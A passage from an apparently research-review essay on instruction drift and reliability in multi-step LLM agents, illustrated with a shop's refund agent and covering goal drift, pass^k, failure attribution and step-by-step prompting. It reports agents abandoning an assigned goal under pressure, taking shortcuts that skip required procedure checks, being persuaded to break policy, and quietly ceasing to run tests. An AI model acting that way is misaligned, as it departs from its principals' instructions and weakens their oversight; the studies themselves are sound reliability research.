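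Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had done this for errors in a calculation. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

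To find out why, the researchers filled the earlier turns with answers they wrote in the model's own format, and chose what share of them was wrong. When none were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. As they raised the share of wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, although the task and the length stayed the same. They call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training rewards a model for predicting text that fits what came before, and another error fits a history full of errors.

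Self-conditioning also affected larger models, but not reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. This is the main change in newer models, and it weakens the case that self-conditioning causes drift in current agents. However, the evidence concerns sums, and an agent that can reason past a wrong total might still copy the layout of its last ten messages.

### Remembering a rule and breaking it

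A model can drift for any of these reasons without having lost the instruction. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could still state the rules they broke. Each conversation began with one standing rule, such as always answering with exactly three bullet points, followed by questions on the same subject that didn't mention the rule. At turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, the researchers made two copies of the conversation. The model answered the next question in one copy and listed the rules it was under in the other.

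The average score fell only slightly, from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12. Li and colleagues had seen an older model drift within eight rounds, so most current models seem much better at following a single rule over a short conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, with an overall score of 62 percent and a drop from 64 percent at turn 3 to 54 percent at turn 12. It produced 47 of the 79 failures.

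Scores fell further in longer conversations. In a test with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's score fell from 96 percent at turn 12 to 82.5 percent at turn 50, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell only from 100 to 95 percent.

In 70 of the 79 failures, or 89 percent, the model could state the rule when asked. Without Gemini, the share was 84 percent. These figures call for some caution because Zhu and Yuan counted an answer as a failure if it either broke the rule or didn't properly answer the question. When they scored the two separately on 70 new responses, 57 obeyed the rule, but only 40 of those also answered the question properly. The model recalled the rule in only three of the 13 responses that broke it. Most of the other ten came from Gemini, which never restated its rule in this smaller test.

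A more convincing test leaves out Gemini, covers only rules about numbers, format and logic, and uses a program to check whether models followed them. At turn 50, the six models broke the rule in 7 of 72 responses, and in all seven cases they could recite it. Five of the seven failures involved rules that required the model to count something in its own response, such as words. It is doubtful that the long conversation caused those five failures, since models also have trouble with counting rules in a single response.

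Recall is thus a poor test of whether an agent still follows a rule. If the shop asks its refund agent mid-case whether it remembers the rule on card numbers, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the agent's next e-mail will follow it.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, draw the same distinction in a taxonomy of how agents fail at long tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and sorted the failures into seven categories. Three of the categories concern history:

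- *Catastrophic forgetting* means that a constraint is still in the context but the agent overlooks it. One shopping agent filtered for new goods and much later put a refurbished item in the cart.
- *Memory limitation* means that the information is gone, because the harness cut or summarised it.
- *History error accumulation* means that an early mistake spreads through later steps, as when an agent treats a failed command as a success and builds on it.

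The other categories are planning errors, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions and changes in the environment that the agent fails to notice. Forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together made up 27.5 percent of the failures. The remaining 72.5 percent were errors in carrying out the task, and poor division into subtasks was a leading problem. Most failures on long tasks therefore don't come from a lost instruction, and better reminders would not prevent them.

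A language model assigned these labels from the transcripts. On 40 transcripts, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two human experts was lower, at 0.61. A transcript can show that an agent overlooked a rule that was still in view, but not whether distance, dilution or imitation was the cause. The researchers lengthened their tasks by adding subtasks, which also made the tasks harder.

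### When a subgoal takes over

Arike and colleagues tested four models as a simulated fund manager that had to return to a lasting goal after a temporary one. All four drifted more after a longer temporary phase. In another version, without a temporary goal, the agent received news reports and investor e-mails that put pressure on it to abandon its goal, but it was never ordered to do so. With a plain system prompt that set profit as the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 out of 1.

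A firmer prompt, which described profit as the agent's "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift in every model. Under the hardest conditions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. As the context grew, the agents became more likely to continue any pattern of trades already in it, and this tendency increased along with goal drift. The agents may therefore drift toward the subgoal partly because their context contains many actions that served it, which would make goal drift related to self-conditioning.

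Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Under similar pressure, all except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and gave the full history to a newer model whose system prompt still contained the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, carried on in the wrong direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

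Reasoning helped less here than it had with running totals. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal after taking over, but struggled to pursue it.

With a temporary goal of 32 steps, newer models nearly always detected when it was time to switch back to the original goal. When they continued from a history that GPT-4o-mini had produced with such a temporary goal, most invested new money correctly but failed to sell what the fund had bought for the temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

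In another of their experiments, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The new prompt was as explicit as the old one and just as close to the next decision. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 mostly did too. So in some models, a record of past behaviour can outweigh an explicit instruction.

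The results may not carry over to every kind of work. In the same team's hospital version, where the agent ranks emergency patients, how much an inherited history influenced the agent depended heavily on the setting. Some apparent drift also came from an unclear instruction. GPT-5-mini left old investments in place until the team made explicit in the prompt that the whole budget, including current holdings, had to serve the goal.

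### What a fresh context removes and what a reminder removes

None of these studies compares starting a fresh context with repeating the instruction on the same task. The expected effects of both follow from the causes of instruction drift, and some of the experiments test part of this reasoning.

| Cause | Fresh context | Repeated instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the instruction | removes it | removes it until more text accumulates |
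| Dilution by other text | removes it, apart from what the handoff brings along | reduces it |
| Earlier errors and violations in view | removes them, if the handoff leaves them out | leaves them in view |
| A subgoal in place of the goal | removes the history but not its results | helps in some models |
| A rule the model can't carry out | no effect | no effect |

Distance is the easiest cause to address. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the request for an answer line next to the question would flatten their curve, and Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every seven to ten turns for the models that stopped following them, but neither paper reports a test. Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after failures, and the models recovered fully in 49 of 79 cases. Reminders must also be current. When the user had changed a rule but the program kept repeating the old version, models followed the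 old version in 26 of 35 responses.

We would expect the recovery to be incomplete if the history itself causes part of the harm, because a reminder at turn 20 leaves ten bulleted reports in the transcript. With Sinha and colleagues' error-free histories, models performed better, but their performance still fell as the histories grew longer. A fresh context removes both the earlier errors and the long history.

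A new agent avoids its predecessor's drift only if it starts with a fresh context. In Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment, a separate agent with a correct system prompt picked up its predecessor's drift from the transcript. A shop that gives its Reply step a new agent but hands over the complete conversation therefore still exposes that agent to the cause of the drift. Handing over a short note instead avoids most of this, unless the note describes the subgoal as the goal. For example, if the agent in the Identify step has spent twenty messages calming an angry customer and writes "priority: keep the customer happy", the agent in the Decide step will start with the wrong aim even though its context is clean.

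Neither remedy fixes every failure. A model that miscounts its own words will still miscount them in a fresh context with the rule in the last line. GPT-4o-mini failed at turn 5 in every one of Gamage's trials, so there is no earlier compliance to restore. An ambiguous instruction stays ambiguous however often the agent reads it. Neither remedy reverses actions already taken outside the context, either. The refund agent's goodwill credit stays on the customer's account, and the next agent will cancel it only if its instructions or the note tell it to check for one.

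## How is the reliability of a multi-step agent measured?

The shop has to decide how to measure reliability before it can say whether narrower prompts improve its refund agent's reliability. Researchers commonly use four measures, and a new design can improve one while worsening another.

| Measure | What the shop would count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success per step | steps that the agent got right | how errors add up over a case, and whether later steps repair them |
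| Success on the whole task | cases with the right result | where a failed case went wrong, and whether the agent broke a rule on the way to a good result |
| Compliance per rule | rules obeyed, out of those that applied | whether the agent settled the case, and how much each violation mattered |
| Consistency | repeated runs of a case that end the same way | whether they end well |

A high success rate per step can hide a low success rate for the whole task. If an agent gets each of 50 dependent steps right 99 percent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes the task only 61 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues cite this compounding to explain why agents that do well on short tasks almost always fail on long ones. The calculation is only a guide, because agents notice and fix some mistakes, while other mistakes make further ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found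 with running totals.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. An agent that repeats the same search ten times adds ten successful steps to its record without making progress. Wang and colleagues therefore define the length of a task as the fewest actions needed to complete it, such as eight for finding and buying headphones under $200.

### Succeeding every time

The usual measure of consistency comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In this test, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent must resolve the request with database tools while following a written policy. The conversation differs from run to run, so an agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time.

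Pass^k is the chance that k independent trials of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that works, but not tasks like issuing a customer's refund, where an agent can't make several attempts and keep the best one.

Three agents with the same mean success rate of 90 percent would look alike in a test with one run per task, but their pass^8 can differ. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each task has a pass^8 of 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent. One that always succeeds at half of the tasks and succeeds at the other half 80 percent of the time has a pass^8 of 58 percent. One that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and never at the tenth has a pass^8 of 90 percent. The shop would probably prefer the third agent, whose failures are predictable,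 since it could learn which cases to send to a human.

GPT-4o succeeded at about 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all of eight attempts, was about 25 percent. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

To estimate pass^k for one task, Yao and colleagues run n trials, count the c successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k trials contains only successes:

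pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With few trials, this estimate is very rough. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), 8 successes in 10 trials give a pass^8 of 2.2 percent, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80 percent would succeed eight times in a row 17 percent of the time. With ten trials, the estimate for one task can only be 0, 2, 20 or 100 percent, so it is useful only as an average over many tasks.

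Later work has adapted pass^k. *SEATauBench* (2026), which builds on τ-bench's 2025 successor, divides pass^3 by the mean success rate to measure an agent's consistency relative to its ability. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures how pass^k falls as tasks take longer, which τ-bench can't do because its tasks are short.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat reliability as separate from accuracy. Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and the harm it does when it breaks a rule. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times per task on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files.

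To measure the consistency of outcomes, they average (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The agent with a 90 percent chance on every task would score 0.64. An agent that always fails every task would score a perfect 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

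Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The newest models broke far fewer rules and predicted their own success more accurately, but their outcomes remained only modestly consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. A program that controls the order of steps would automatically raise the score for consistent order, even if the shop's refunds became no more accurate.

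### The right result by the wrong route

τ-bench judges a run by the final state of the database and by whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. They accepted this because many different conversations can lead to the same correct result, and a program can compare two databases quickly and without subjective judgement.

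*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, recommends measuring the whole run, because an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout the task. Tests of procedure-following do this by comparing the logged tool calls with those the procedure requires. An agent can skip some checks and still meet Schabert and Peters's threshold of half the required tools. Requiring one exact sequence would be too strict, because it would fail an agent that checked for fraud before checking the thirty-day limit, even when the policy allows either order. A fair path score covers only the steps and order that the policy prescribes.

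Researchers can't answer every question about a conversation from tool logs. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read complete τ-bench runs and look for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where a customer persuaded the agent to break policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation.

Language models that judge whether an agent succeeded can be badly wrong. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether τ-bench runs had succeeded. The model labeled 99 percent of them failures, and the probabilities it gave ranked the runs no better than chance. Successful and failed runs can end with the same polite handover to a human, so the text alone may not show whether a run succeeded.

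Automated grading also requires a correct answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

### Which agent failed, and when?

When a multi-agent pipeline fails, its operators want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which three experts marked the responsible agent and step. The labeling took them 84 hours, and each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the labels.

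The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but only in 14.2 percent of cases. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Newer models do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole-log method with Claude Opus 5. They also had the model draw a graph of how each agent's output influenced later outputs, then trace the failure back through it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model doesn't know the solution to the task.

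| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51 | 14 | 53 | 4 |
| Whole log, Opus 5 | 67 | 46 | 50 | 22 |
| Influence graph, Opus 5 | 71 | 55 | 64 | 29 |

Even the best of these methods misses the exact step in about 70% of the hand-built team's failures, which have much longer logs.

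Scores on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, are higher. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the faulty step in up to 80 percent of a sample of its text runs and the agent responsible in up to 85 percent. But the failures in this dataset are artificial. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026).

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed that inserted errors can be easy to recognise. For two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-based classifier found 95 to 100 percent of the faulty steps by reading each step's reasoning in isolation. On another dataset, a similar classifier found 66 percent of inserted errors but only 20 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 and 55 percent respectively. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can trace the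 failures of a real refund pipeline.

Many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed τ-bench runs and found only 66 in which some action had made the correct result impossible to reach. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. By convention, the label for such a run goes on the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end, so always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time across their data. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that picks a step without reading the run.

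Researchers also disagree about which agent is responsible for a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hold a later agent responsible if its job was to catch the mistake and it missed it. Suppose the Identify agent picks the wrong order and the Decide agent, whose job includes checking the order, fails to notice. Identify is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but Decide is responsible under Chen and colleagues'.

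The shop's logs also affect how well it can trace a failure. In 220 failed runs studied by Chen and colleagues, the tracing model identified the right step 30 percent of the time when it could read each agent's inputs and the system's setup, but 17 percent when it saw only outputs. Logging inputs is especially important with narrow prompts. If the Reply agent prints a card number, its output looks the same whether it ignored the rule or never received it. The shop needs a record of the agent's prompt to know which problem to fix.

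With accuracy this limited, tracing works better for finding patterns than for explaining a single case. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built team, although they were often wrong about individual runs.

### A fair comparison

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent. They used the same model, tasks, available tools, scoring and step limits, and ran the main tests three times. They let the role prompts and the number of tokens vary, and one system used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent. That is a reasonable way to choose between complete systems, but it can't show whether narrow instructions caused a difference. A test of narrow against full instructions has to hold more fixed:

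- *Model.* Every role needs the same version with the same reasoning settings.
- *Tools.* Narrowly instructed agents often get fewer tools as well, and having fewer to choose from may help on its own. Both designs should offer the same tools at each step.
- *Total tokens.* A pipeline that makes more calls may do better because it spends more computation on the task. The single agent should have the same total budget, which it could use to review its work.
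- *Wording of the rules.* Rabanser and colleagues found that rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning substantially affected some models' success. The narrow prompts should copy the rules word for word from the full one.
- *Number of retries.* If each of four steps works 90 percent of the time, 66 percent of cases succeed. If a program detects every failure and allows one more attempt with the same chance, 96 percent do. An experimenter who allowed retries only in the pipeline would wrongly credit the narrow prompts with the gain.

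If the designs also differ in history, number of agents or control of order, the result still measures the combination.

### Comparing task by task

Both designs should run on the same tasks, because some refund cases are much harder than others. A paired test then uses only the tasks that one design passes and the other fails.

Suppose the full prompt succeeds in 70 of 100 cases and the narrow prompts succeed in 78 of the same 100. The narrow prompts might have fixed ten failures and caused two new ones. If neither design were better, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. If they fixed 24 and caused 16, the totals would be the same, but the probability would be about 27 percent. The shop would also want to read those 16 cases, since the narrow prompts may have left out something the agent needed.

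One run per case isn't enough to distinguish a real change from an agent's ordinary inconsistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds paired tests over repeated runs to pass^k, to show which tasks became more reliable and which less. But repeated runs don't replace a varied set of tasks. Running each of 50 cases eight times gives the shop a better estimate for those 50, but it isn't equivalent to testing 400 different cases.

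## Does it help to show one agent only its current step?

The most direct test of narrow instructions uses one agent in one conversation. The agent either has the whole procedure in its system prompt or receives it one step at a time, with the same model and rules. Schabert and Peters ran this test in 15,475 trials with four models. By their main measure, all four followed the procedure more closely when they received it step by step. However, only the weakest model became more accurate, and the other three gave fewer correct answers.

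An agent that gets one step at a time reads fewer rules and can't choose what to do next. Other researchers have changed one of these without changing the other. Their results suggest that capable models benefit mainly from having something outside the agent track the procedure, and less from reading fewer rules.

### The whole procedure or one step at a time

Schabert and Peters used SOP-Bench, a collection of more than 2,000 tasks based on business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods, admitting patients and detecting referral fraud. Each task has simulated tools and a known answer. They first rewrote the procedures so that each step named the tool to call, gave the decision thresholds and covered unusual cases. Both conditions used the rewritten text.

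Four open-weight models, the small Ministral 3 8B and three much larger ones, attempted each task once under each condition. The main results cover 12 of the 13 domains, because the remaining procedure branched too widely for the adherence measure. A grounded success is a correct answer from an adherent run, in which the agent called at least half of the required tools.

| Model | Adherent runs, whole procedure → steps | Grounded successes, whole procedure → steps | Change in all correct answers |
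|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Correct answers from agents that had bypassed the procedure fell from between 2.1 and 4.5 percent of runs to 0.3 percent or less. This partly follows from the design, since the server withholds the next step until the agent reports on the current one. The drop also explains much of the change in accuracy. About two thirds of Ministral's gain in grounded successes came from answers that had been correct before but had lacked the required work. All of DeepSeek's lost accuracy came from such shortcuts, while 2.9 of the 4.7 points GLM 5 lost were answers it had previously reached by following the procedure.

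The adherence measure doesn't account for the order of the tool calls or what the agent did with the results. When Schabert and Peters required the agent to call every expected tool instead of half of them, adherence under step-by-step delivery fell from 87 to 84 percent for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83 percent for Kimi. They don't trust this stricter measure either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task needs. The study therefore shows that the strong models made fewer large omissions, but it doesn't show that they completed more of the work.

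The agents also became somewhat more predictable. Among adherent runs, the share that used the most common sequence of tools in a domain rose from 65 to 78 percent for DeepSeek and from 70 to 77 percent for GLM 5. The smaller rises for Kimi and Ministral could be due to chance, and Ministral used about 50 percent more distinct sequences than before. Each task ran only once per condition, so these figures compare different cases in the same domain and don't show whether the same refund case would end the same way twice.

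### A few domains account for the gain

In a domain about detecting falsified web traffic, giving agents one step at a time instead of the whole procedure raised DeepSeek's rate of grounded success from 9 to 68 percent and Ministral's from 6 to 64 percent. GLM 5 rose from 48 to 100 percent on patient intake. But the average over all four models fell by 22 points on video classification and by 14 on one version of referral fraud, where Ministral fell from 60 to 38 percent. Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to decision trees, in which an agent may need to see later branches before it can choose well.

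The traffic domain has a large effect on the averages. With each domain weighted equally, Ministral gained about 6 points across all twelve domains, but only a little over 1 point when traffic is excluded. The other three models lost between 1 and 5 points on average across the remaining eleven. Step-by-step delivery therefore seems to help when an agent would otherwise fail to carry out a procedure, and to have little effect or do some harm elsewhere. A shop whose refund agent already runs its checks probably won't see Ministral's average gain.

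Rewriting the procedures had a larger effect than dividing them into steps. In a preliminary comparison with DeepSeek, correct answers rose from 61 percent with the original text to 83 percent with the rewritten text. Delivering the rewritten text in steps lowered the figure to 78 percent. The rewriting may also have favoured the step-by-step condition, because the researchers corrected procedures in four domains using records from step-by-step runs on the test tasks, but made no similar corrections using runs from the other condition.

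The records did make faults easier to find. In a pilot of a customer-service procedure, they showed that the agent chose "escalated" before it had considered "resolved". Another agent reordered the two branches within a minute, and the disadvantage of step-by-step delivery shrank from 14 points to 4.

### What the extra calls cost

With step-by-step delivery, the harness resends the growing conversation to the model at each step. Costs rose by a factor of 2.1 to 2.9 and running times by 2.2 to 2.8. For Kimi, the cost of a case rose from 2.1 to 4.4 cents and the running time from 37 to 81 seconds. Prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse the processing of text it has already seen, would reduce the difference, but the study didn't use it.

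Ministral, a small model, cost 1.0 cent per case when shown one step at a time and reached 67.5 percent grounded success. GLM 5 with the whole procedure in its prompt cost 2.1 cents and reached 84.8 percent. A shop that wants correct refunds may therefore do better to buy a stronger model than to show a weaker one a step at a time, though a bank that has to prove which checks it ran might choose differently.

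The step-by-step agent had shorter instructions, but it also had no control over the order of its steps, and only it received extra advice, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. The study can't separate the effects of these three differences. Schabert and Peters suggest an experiment in which the agent sees one step at a time but can ask for any step. This would keep the instructions short while giving the agent back control of the order.

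### A state machine that changes the prompt and the tools

The agent in *One Step at a Time* kept its earlier instructions in the transcript. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the whole prompt and the tools at each step. Their benchmark contains 703 simulated customer-support conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. A graph describes each procedure, with a node for each task and conditions for moving to the next.

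The static agent has the whole graph in its system prompt, written as if-then rules, and can use all the tools. The dynamic agent has only the current node's instructions and tools. After each tool call, a program, rather than the model, chooses the next node. It checks the result against the conditions, such as whether a loan applicant's risk level is "acceptable", and loads the matching node.

A conversation scores 0 if the agent omits a tool call, adds one or makes calls in the wrong order. Otherwise the score is the share of correct parameters, such as order numbers, in its calls. The researchers tested ordinary conversations, ones in which a tool fails, and ones in which the customer can't supply a necessary detail.

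| Model | Ordinary, static → dynamic | Failed tool, static → dynamic | Missing detail, static → dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.33 → 0.82 | 0.26 → 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.23 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.35 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

For both GPT models, the shorter prompt made no difference when nothing went wrong. The whole gain came from the disturbed conversations, where the right response is usually to stop. The static agents often carried on with later steps, and a single extra call reduced the score to 0. The dynamic agent doesn't have the tools for later steps until the program moves it to them. The program's control of the path could therefore explain all of GPT-4o's improvement, from an average of 0.56 to 0.72.

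Claude 3.5 Haiku is different, because its score more than doubled even in ordinary conversations. The full prompt may have given it too many rules to follow, a problem weak models also have in single-response tests. But showing it only the current step also left it with fewer tools to choose from and no branches to work out. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to test an agent that kept the full prompt while the program locked the tools for later steps.

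Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses this kind of state machine to handle more than 6,000 customer calls a day. The models in their benchmark are all from 2024, so the gains may differ in size for current models.

### Firmer control with all the rules in view

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) made the missing comparison for a different kind of task. They gave every agent the complete instructions and varied only how firmly a record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps controlled the agent's actions.

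Their agent manages a procurement project. A brief lists ten or fifteen steps and their dependencies, with an instruction to do each step once. Over 44 messages, a simulated user asks for the steps out of order and changes the plan midway. Some messages are traps, in which the user may ask for a step that isn't ready yet or mention a finished step in a way that sounds like a new order. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every requested and permitted step once, repeats a step only when the user explicitly orders it, and does nothing else.

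The researchers compared four levels of control:

- *Transcript.* The agent has the brief and the conversation and must work out the state of the project itself.
- *Checklist.* Each message comes with an accurate list of what is done, blocked or cancelled.
- *Directive.* A program works out which step the user means and tells the agent what to do, for example that the step is already done.
- *Enforcement.* The program gives the same directive and also refuses to record any action that would violate the state of the project.

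The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for projects with fifteen steps and many dependencies, with 128 episodes behind each figure.

| Control | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 32 | 50 | 63 |
| Checklist | 36 | 59 | 88 |
| Directive | 75 | 87 | 95 |
| Enforcement | 97 | 98 | 93 |

An accurate checklist helped little without reasoning. In one episode, the agent wrote that the checklist already marked the step as done, then repeated the step. A list that the agent kept itself worked better, even though nobody checked it for accuracy. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70 percent of ten-step projects and 79 percent of fifteen-step projects with its own list, compared with 55 and 59 percent with the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state influences an agent more than reading it.

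Directives depend on the agent obeying them, and better models obey more often. When a directive told the agent not to act, Qwen3.6-35B complied 85 percent of the time, Qwen3-235B 95 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro every time. Under enforcement, obedience hardly matters because the program refuses wrong actions. Even an agent that tried to carry out every request, whatever the state of the project, would succeed in 99 percent of episodes. The last row barely changes between models because it mostly measures whether the program has the right plan, rather than how well the agent follows it.

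The gap between directives and enforcement also depends on how replies are scored. Agents sometimes quoted a step's completion code while declining to repeat the step, and the main scoring counted this as repeating it. Under alternative scoring that counted these replies as refusals, enforcement was no longer significantly better than directives for Qwen3-235B.

On airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, enforcement raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39 to 54 percent. Showing the model the state without enforcement raised it to 52 percent. The same enforcement made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted changes that the policy forbids. If a refund agent never tries to pay before the fraud check, a lock on the refund tool won't improve its results.

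### Fewer rules or less control?

Zhang and colleagues' agents improved even though every rule stayed in their context, so outside control can help on its own. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) compared this effect with that of hiding instructions. Its system translates a procedure into a program and shows the agent only the part that is currently running. In the control condition, the agent saw the whole program, with a cursor marking the current part. For strong models, the cursor alone recovered most of the gain in correct refusals, and hiding the rest added a smaller amount. A developer using a strong model could therefore get most of this benefit by telling the agent where it is in the full procedure.

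The system in *Compile, Then Page* made weaker models worse, whereas Schabert and Peters's weakest model, Ministral, was the only one of theirs that became more accurate. The form of the instructions may explain the difference. Ministral received a plain step that named the tool to call, while the agents in *Compile, Then Page* had to read program-like code and judge whether the evidence satisfied a rule, which may be too hard for a small model even when the prompt is narrow.

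*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested whether an agent can keep its own place in a procedure. The researchers turned the customer-service policies of τ²-bench into graphs. Before each reply to the customer, a second model, the verifier, reads the policy, the graph and the conversation. It then identifies the next requirement and adds a message with instructions for the agent. A program stores the position in the graph between turns. The table shows pass^4 (success in all four attempts) as a percentage, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier.

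| Design | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 48.0 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Verifier with the policy text | 52.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Verifier with the graph | 62.0 | 72.5 | 67.5 |

Giving the agent the graph did little for airline and telecom tasks and made retail results much worse. The same graph helped in all three domains when a separate model used it to track the agent's position. A verifier that had only the policy text was far less useful in telecom, where the policy has the most steps that must happen in a fixed order, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it. The retail gain is less certain. It comes from 40 tasks, and on the full set of 114 the advantage over the agent alone shrank to 2 points, which could be chance.

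The agent in this design can still act out of order. If it tries to change a customer's account before the graph allows it, the program removes the call and asks the verifier for new guidance. The program then stops blocking calls until the customer's next message, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the agent its next step at the right time, which can be done while leaving it some control over the order.

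Some model still has to read everything, and in this setup it does so before every reply. Kang and colleagues put the verifier's cost at about 40 cents per conversation. Their main comparison does not give the agent working without a verifier an equivalent budget to check its own work.

Together, these experiments suggest that capable models benefit little from reading fewer rules. GPT-4o gained nothing from shorter prompts in ordinary conversations, and in *Compile, Then Page* the cursor produced most of the improvement even when the model could see the full program. The benefit may be larger for weaker models, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's results suggest, but none of these experiments isolates it.

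### Repeating an instruction just before it matters

A developer can also leave all the rules in the prompt and repeat one of them when the agent is about to need it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes such reminders in OpenDev, an open-source programming agent. Bui found that when the system prompt said to run the tests after every edit, the agent did so at first but quietly stopped after about twenty tool calls.

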